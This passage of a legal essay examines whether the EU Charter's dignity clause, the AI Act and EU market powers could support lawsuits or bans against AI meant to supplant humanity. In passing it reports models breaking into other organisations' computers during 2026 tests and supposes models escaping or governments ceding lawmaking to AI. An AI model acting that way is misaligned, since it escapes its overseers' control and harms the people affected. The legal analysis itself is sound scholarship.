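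The teacher first needs a right of her own. Egenberger had missed a job interview and the widows were owed money, but the teacher has lost nothing yet and is in the same position as everyone else. If she fears that the model will kill her, she at least has a personal interest in the outcome. That interest is much weaker if she fears that people will dwindle over several centuries, because she can still live out her life as before.

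She must then show that EU law covers the training run, since otherwise the Charter does not apply. It isn't enough for EU law to concern the same subject. According to the European e-Justice Portal, which explains when the Charter applies to national measures, an EU provision must lay down a rule that serves as the reference in the field concerned. The teacher could cite the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which in the Commission's view begin with pre-training. If the French court decided that they begin only on release, she would probably lose at this point. (The case law on when member states are "implementing" EU law is itself contested. Ward (2025), in *From Copper-Fastening Competence to Workable Structural Rule*, criticises it and proposes amending Article 51.)

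Even if the AI Act applies, it may hurt her case. Prechal explains that when fundamental rights conflict, courts must take into account the balance that EU legislators have already struck. They chose to let companies train powerful models if the companies assess and reduce the systemic risks. If the Paris company neglects these duties, the teacher has a stronger complaint, but it is about the AI Act, which the Commission enforces. If the company fulfils them, she is asking the judge to forbid what the legislators allowed.

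The remedy is also a problem. In most of the employment cases, the judge could set aside a national rule that blocked the claim. No French statute authorizes the company to train its model. Training is allowed because nothing forbids it, so the judge has no rule to set aside. The teacher needs an order that creates a new prohibition, and the judge would have to specify how much training is too much and what evidence of safety would let the company resume.

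I think the claim fails mainly because Article 1 does not specify what the company must refrain from doing. Even if a clear rule existed, the claimant would struggle to prove her case, because the company's announcement proves its aim but not that this training run can achieve it.

The teacher would also need a quick decision. After Egenberger won at the Court of Justice, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in her favour. But in September 2025, more than seven years after the Court of Justice's ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court set the Labour Court's judgment aside and sent the case back (FCJP 2025). It accepted the Court of Justice's ruling but wanted the German courts to give more weight to how important a position is to the church's identity (Bundestag's *Der Egenberger-Beschluss des BVerfG vom 29. September 2025* (2025)). A training run may take a few months, so the teacher's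 lawsuit would be pointless without an interim order.

Workers whom AI already affects have better prospects, though not in every case. Costamagna and Grossio think that platform workers, such as delivery riders, could rely on Article 31 to make a private platform tell them about the automated systems that monitor them. But they consider the Charter's protection against unjustified dismissal too conditional to have horizontal effect, so a clerk whom a private employer replaces with an AI system has no direct claim under it. If a person whom AI has actually replaced has no such claim, it is hard to see how somebody who fears the replacement of humankind could have one.

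### Indirect routes

A Charter right can affect a private dispute without binding the company directly. Judges can interpret open concepts in national private law, such as good faith and good morals, in line with fundamental rights. Wischmeyer, a German law professor, cites two 2021 decisions in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that social networks may have to respect fundamental rights in their terms of use. The EU's Digital Services Act has since required platforms to consider Charter rights when they enforce their terms. Legislators could add a similar clause to the AI Act.

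In the Lyon case, the judge might interpret the developer's ordinary duty of care in light of dignity and the right to life. This could help if the developer had ignored obvious precautions. A judge might also refuse to enforce a contract under which an investor pays a laboratory to make humans obsolete, as contrary to public policy. Neither party could then sue on the contract, but they could still carry out the project voluntarily.

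Some national constitutions are more explicit about business than the Charter is. The Greek constitution, which Eurac Research quotes, does not permit private economic initiative to develop "at the expense of freedom and human dignity", and Italy's has a similar article. These clauses would give Greek and Italian judges a firmer basis for interpreting private law. However, a judge who used them to ban a model that complied with the AI Act would face the Act's limits on national rules.

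The other indirect route is to challenge a regulator. The Charter binds the AI Office, and it binds national authorities when they apply the AI Act, so this route does not require horizontal effect. Someone with standing could therefore ask a court to annul an approval that ignored a serious threat to dignity.

The Commission's inaction is harder to challenge, because its power to recall a model is discretionary and individuals rarely have standing in the EU courts. Even a successful claimant would be more likely to get a new decision with proper reasons than an order to stop the training. The EU's promise to apply the AI Convention to companies through the AI Act does not give individuals a separate claim.

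The Commission, by contrast, can sue a member state that does nothing. In a 1997 case that Prechal cites, French farmers had for years attacked lorries and destroyed produce from other member states. The Court of Justice held France responsible for failing to take adequate measures against them. The Commission could sue a state that refused to enforce the AI Act against its own companies, but the Court would only require that state to enforce the existing rules.

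The judgment on Hungary may also be relevant to the loss-of-control scenario, because the Court held that a state can breach Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which lists values including dignity and democracy, independently of any other provision. De Groot notes that this requires a "manifest and particularly serious" breach. A government that irrevocably handed its lawmaking to an AI system might well meet that standard. The Commission could then take that government to court, but not the company that supplied the system.

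### Training outside the EU

The teacher's defendant was in her own country, but many leading developers train their models outside the EU. The Charter applies only where EU law does, so even if Article 1 had horizontal effect, the Charter could not bind a foreign developer that the AI Act does not cover.

The EU can still influence how companies train models abroad by setting conditions on access to its market. Under recital 106 of the AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model. Legislators could use the same approach to guard against AI displacing humanity, for example by excluding from the market any model that its developer had no reliable way of stopping during training. Such a rule would have little effect on a company willing to give up its European customers, or on a model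 that escaped before anyone tried to sell it.

EU competition law goes further. In *Intel* (2017), the Court of Justice accepted that EU competition rules can cover conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. Legislators could try to regulate dangerous training on the same basis, though a company would dispute whether a possible future catastrophe is an immediate effect. This would require new legislation, because a court cannot extend the AI Act to foreign laboratories by citing the Charter.

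Enforcement would remain difficult even then. A French court might claim jurisdiction over a Californian company under French rules and order it to stop training a model. If the computers are in Texas, American courts would have to agree to enforce the order. The EU could fine the company's European subsidiary or keep its products off the EU market, but the company could close the subsidiary and finish training the model.

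## Freedom of research and business as limits on an AI ban

A judge is unlikely to derive a detailed ban on AI successors from the word "dignity", but legislators could write one. A developer would then probably challenge the law under the Charter, relying above all on its freedoms of research and business. If that challenge succeeded, it would matter little that dignity permits a ban.

The result depends heavily on what the law prohibits. Suppose the EU is considering three versions:

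- **Compute ban.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, a hundred times the level at which companies must now notify the Commission.
- **Successor ban.** Nobody may develop an AI system with the aim of supplanting humans.
- **Deployment ban.** Companies may develop such a system, but may not sell it or put it into service.

### The freedoms of research and business

Under Article 13 of the Charter, scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and academic freedom "shall be respected". Eurac Research notes that the two phrases differ in strength. It also reports a view that the article matters little in practice because the EU has only modest powers over the arts and sciences.

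The right to conduct research "free of constraint" has limits. According to the official note in FRA's *Article 13*, the right derives mainly from freedom of thought and expression, and can be limited on the same grounds as free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights, such as public safety and health. People must also exercise it "having regard to Article 1", which protects human dignity. This direct link to dignity helps anyone defending a ban, although the note does not identify any research that violates dignity.

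The leading judgment on Article 13, *European Commission v Hungary* (2020), concerns a 2017 Hungarian law on foreign universities. The law let universities from outside the European Economic Area teach in Hungary only if their home country's government had agreed a treaty with Hungary's. It also required foreign universities to teach in their home country. The Court of Justice held that these conditions limited academic freedom because they could deprive universities of the autonomy they need for research and teaching. Kende and Puskas (2020) write that no European court had previously interpreted how Article 13 protects educational institutions.

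A ban on training large models would restrict research more directly than a rule about where a university teaches, so Article 13 of the Charter would surely apply to a university laboratory. It is less clear how far a company could rely on it. The article protects "scientific research" without specifying who does it, but much of the work in a commercial laboratory is product development. A court might treat that work as business, which Article 16 protects much less strongly.

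In *Sky Österreich GmbH v Österreichischer Rundfunk* (2013), a broadcaster had bought exclusive rights to events of high public interest. An EU directive required it to let competitors use its signal for short news reports and to charge them no more than the extra cost of providing access. The Court upheld the directive, inferring from the cautious wording of Article 16 that public authorities may limit business through "a broad range of interventions" in the public interest.

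The broadcaster could not rely on its right to property either, because it had signed its contract after the directive entered into force. The Court added that property does not include mere commercial opportunities. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that planned a training run after a ban took effect would lose no property if it had to cancel the run. A company that had already trained a forbidden model would have a better claim.

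### Why dignity mattered more in the German stem-cell debate

Research has stronger protection under the German Basic Law. Article 5(3) declares research free without mentioning any limits. The limits in Article 5(2), such as general laws and the protection of young people, apply to freedom of expression, not to research. German lawyers infer that only other constitutional values, and not ordinary policy goals, can justify restricting research.

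Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002 let researchers import embryonic stem cells only if someone had obtained them before 1 January of that year. Hillgruber (2008), in *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung „Änderung des Stammzellgesetzes“*, recounts that the legislators thought the unreserved guarantee of research freedom made a complete import ban unjustifiable. Another lawyer argued that the rules going beyond the cut-off date protected mere moral convictions. Anyone who wanted a complete ban therefore needed a constitutional value to set against research freedom, and dignity was the strongest one available, which helps explain why it mattered so much in the stem-cell debate.

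Hillgruber, a law professor in Bonn, told a parliamentary committee that the legislators had misunderstood research freedom. In his view, research freedom stops the state from judging research but gives researchers no power over other people's rights. He concluded that restricting the use of cells from destroyed embryos did not interfere with it. He also argued that the embryos' dignity set an insurmountable limit and obliged legislators to completely ban importing or using such cells. Parliament disagreed, and later in 2008 it moved the cut-off date to May 2007.

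Hillgruber's view of research freedom would make it easy to ban AI that is likely to kill people, since no researcher has a right to dispose of other people's lives. That reasoning would not justify banning a system that peacefully replaces humanity without violating anyone's rights. To ban research on such a system, German legislators would need a constitutional value that does not belong to any particular person. The obvious candidate is the dignity of the human species, which is disputed.

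An AI ban would depend less on dignity under EU law, because Article 52(1) of the Charter lets legislators limit research to meet "objectives of general interest recognised by the Union" or to protect the rights of others. They could therefore justify a ban by citing public safety, without showing that displacement violates dignity.

### The EU's power to enact a ban

A law that the EU had no power to adopt is invalid even if it respects fundamental rights. The most likely basis for a ban is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the internal market power used to adopt the AI Act. The Court has defined the limits of this power mainly in cases about tobacco.

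A 1998 EU directive banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany challenged it, and the Court annulled it in *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000). The Court held that the treaty gives legislators no "general power to regulate the internal market". A market law must genuinely improve how the market works, by removing obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. It can also prevent future obstacles, but only if they are likely.

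A ban on tobacco advertisements in magazines could have met this test, because magazines cross borders and member states were increasingly restricting such advertisements. But banning them on parasols and ashtrays in cafés did nothing to help trade. The judges could not rewrite the directive, so they annulled all of it.

The Court also held that public health may be a decisive reason for a market law as long as the law meets these conditions. In *Swedish Match AB and Swedish Match UK Ltd v Secretary of State* (2004), it upheld a ban on selling tobacco for oral use everywhere in the EU except Sweden. Three member states had already banned it, and more national rules would probably have obstructed trade. In *Philip Morris Brands SARL and Others v Secretary of State for Health* (2016), the Court found that Article 114 supported the whole of a new tobacco directive, including its rules on flavoured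 tobacco and electronic cigarettes.

The EU can therefore use market law to keep a product off the market entirely. This supports the deployment ban, which legislators could add to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices.

Development is harder to cover, because training a model is not in itself trade. The best precedent is *The Queen v Secretary of State for Health* (2002). The EU had capped the levels of tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarettes, and had banned companies from making stronger ones in the EU, even for export. The Court accepted that the ban on manufacture did not directly improve the market, but upheld it because it stopped companies from circumventing the ban on selling stronger cigarettes in the EU, for instance by illegally reimporting exported ones.

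A trained model is easier to smuggle than a cigarette because anyone who obtains the file can copy it. The EU could therefore argue that it has to ban the development of successors to enforce a ban on selling them. This argument works only if the EU also bans sales. It is weaker for a university that never intends to release its model, unless the model is likely to leak.

The EU could also justify a ban as a way to prevent distorted competition. Member states can probably still ban the development of AI successors on their own, and if Austria did so but France did not, laboratories might move to France. In the advertising case, the Court accepted that different national rules on tobacco sponsorship distorted competition appreciably because they caused sports events to relocate. The relocation of laboratories seems comparable. But the distortion must be more than an abstract risk, and no member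 state appears to have banned AI successors. An Austrian ban would therefore strengthen the legal case for an EU-wide ban, even if it did little to protect humanity directly.

If Article 114 proved insufficient, legislators could turn to Article 352 of the same treaty. It can fill gaps in the EU's powers, but every member state's government would have to agree.

### The three bans under Article 52(1)

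Article 52(1) requires that a limit on a Charter right be "provided for by law", which means developers must be able to tell what the law forbids. The compute ban meets this requirement best, because a company can calculate how much computing a training run will need. The successor ban is much vaguer. It is unclear whether a system designed to run one ministry "supplants" humans, and an inspector would have to infer the developer's aim from documents and advertisements. The deployment ban has the same problem. Legislators could reduce this vagueness by naming technical features, such as a mechanism that prevents people from switching the system off.

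The law must also respect the essence of the right. The Court did not need to define the essence of research freedom in the Hungarian case, but all three bans would probably respect it, because researchers could still study AI, publish their findings and argue that machines should replace people. A law against publishing theories of superintelligence would come much closer to violating it.

Hillgruber argues that research freedom mainly stops the state from judging research. If he is right, the successor ban is more suspect on this point than the compute ban, because it singles out one research goal, while the compute ban applies a numerical threshold to everyone. Still, the successor ban only forbids people to build a system, so they remain free to hold and express ideas.

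Legislators then need a legitimate aim. Public safety is enough if AI might kill people, and democracy, a founding value of the EU, is enough if people might lose control of their governments. Preventing the peaceful replacement of humanity is harder to justify as an aim, because the EU treaties do not list the continuation of humankind among the Union's objectives. Legislators would do better to rely on the other two aims, even if peaceful replacement worries them most.

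The Court also checks whether a law really pursues its stated aim. Hungary argued that its rules protected public order and prevented deceptive practices, and it lost because the rules did not meet those objectives. An EU ban that exempted European companies would raise the same doubt about its aim.

A ban must be suitable, but it does not have to solve the whole problem. Opponents would point out that laboratories outside the EU could continue, and that a company could avoid the successor ban by describing its system as an office assistant. The compute ban covers companies whatever their aims, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so legislators would have to lower its threshold over time.

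Necessity is the most difficult step for the compute ban. Legislators may not choose a strict measure if a milder one would work equally well, and a developer could propose the deployment ban or a licensing system as the milder option. The Court rejected a similar argument in *Swedish Match*, holding that technical standards, labels and limits on sales to minors would not prevent harm as effectively as a ban because they would let a harmful product "gain a place in the market". EU legislators could reply that a ban on deployment alone comes too late, since several models broke into other organisations' computers during tests in the summer of 2026.

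But the Court considered oral tobacco harmful in any event, whereas many models above a compute threshold might be harmless and useful. The Court could reasonably ask why requiring a licence that depends on safety tests would not be enough for such models. The successor ban is easier to defend because it leaves researchers free to build equally powerful systems for other purposes.

Finally, the Court weighs the burden of the law against its benefits. The compute ban might prevent researchers from developing models that could find new medicines, and companies would lose much of their most valuable work. The other two bans are far less burdensome. The deployment ban mainly affects business, and in the tobacco case the Court accepted the complete loss of one product as a proportionate limit on the freedom to pursue an occupation.

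The deployment ban would therefore very probably survive a legal challenge, and the successor ban probably would too if the EU also banned the sale of such systems. The compute ban is much more doubtful, although it might do the most to prevent an accidental loss of control. Whether it survived would depend largely on the evidence of danger.

### How much evidence legislators need

EU courts let legislators act before anyone has proved a danger. For example, a 1998 regulation banned four antibiotics used to make farm animals grow faster. Legislators feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to people, making important medicines useless. No one had proved this link, and an EU scientific committee had concluded that one of the antibiotics, virginiamycin, posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it in animal feed.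 Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court.

The General Court upheld the ban on antibiotic additives in 2002. It held that legislators do not need conclusive scientific evidence, but they may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" based on mere conjecture (quoted in Segnana, 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). There must be some probability of harm, and legislators cannot demand "zero risk", according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

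Scientists must first assess the danger as thoroughly as they can in the time available. Politicians then decide how much risk society should accept. They may depart from the scientists' advice, but, as Segnana notes, their reasons must meet at least the same scientific standard as that advice.

Much of this reasoning would help to defend a ban on dangerous AI. The court gave weight to antibiotic resistance being "virtually irreversible", and a permanent loss of human control would be too. In a parallel case brought by the manufacturer Alpharma, the court upheld the ban on another antibiotic that the committee had not assessed individually, because legislators already knew enough about related antibiotics to exclude the whole class. Legislators could defend a compute threshold in the same way, without testing every model above it. They had also described the antibiotic ban as an interim measure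 that they could reconsider after further investigation. A compute ban that expired after three years would likewise be easier to defend than a permanent one.

The evidence about AI is weaker in one important respect: the incidents of 2026 show that people can lose control of a single model, but not that they could lose control of their societies for good. Scientists had observed antibiotic resistance around the world, and a study on live rats provided new evidence that it could pass from animals to people. A court would have to decide how far legislators may extrapolate from the smaller AI danger to the larger one. A forecast that AI companions will depopulate the world over three centuries would look much more hypothetical.

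If legislators obtained a careful assessment from independent experts, the court would review the legislators' conclusions only for manifest errors. Because of this deference, the same evidence could be strong enough for legislators to defend a ban on an AI system, but too weak for a claimant to get a court to require one.

### Why a court might avoid the question of dignity

The test in Article 52(1) involves weighing a ban's harms against its benefits. If the Court held that developing an AI successor violates human dignity, it would not do this weighing, because dignity is absolute. The developer could not rely on research freedom either, since researchers must exercise it with regard to Article 1.

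That finding would make the successor ban easy to uphold, but it would affect many other laws. The deployment ban would become inadequate because it allows people to develop the system. Claimants could argue that the EU should have banned development long ago, and that the AI Act's exemptions for research were unlawful. The judges would also have to explain which systems violate dignity. Legislators could not relax the rule later if it proved too burdensome.

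A court that only has to decide whether a ban is valid can avoid all this by upholding it on safety grounds. It could also follow *Omega*, accept protecting dignity as a legitimate aim, and still ask whether the ban is proportionate.

Opponents of a ban can also invoke dignity. When Swedish Match challenged the oral tobacco ban again, a British court referred the case to Luxembourg. *CJEU Case C-151/17 / Opinion* records that the New Nicotine Alliance, a charity that promotes less harmful alternatives to smoking, argued that the ban violated human dignity, private life and access to medical treatment. The Court upheld the ban again in 2018. Delhomme's *The Ban on Tobacco for Oral Use Upheld* reports that it found no breach of Article 1.

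Patients hoping for new treatments, or people whose AI companions had become illegal, might make a similar argument. If both sides relied on dignity, the fact that dignity is absolute could not settle the dispute, and the judges would have to decide whose claim concerned dignity. That would give them another reason to decide the case on ordinary grounds. Defenders of the prohibitive reading might then get the law they wanted without a judgment that Article 1 required it.
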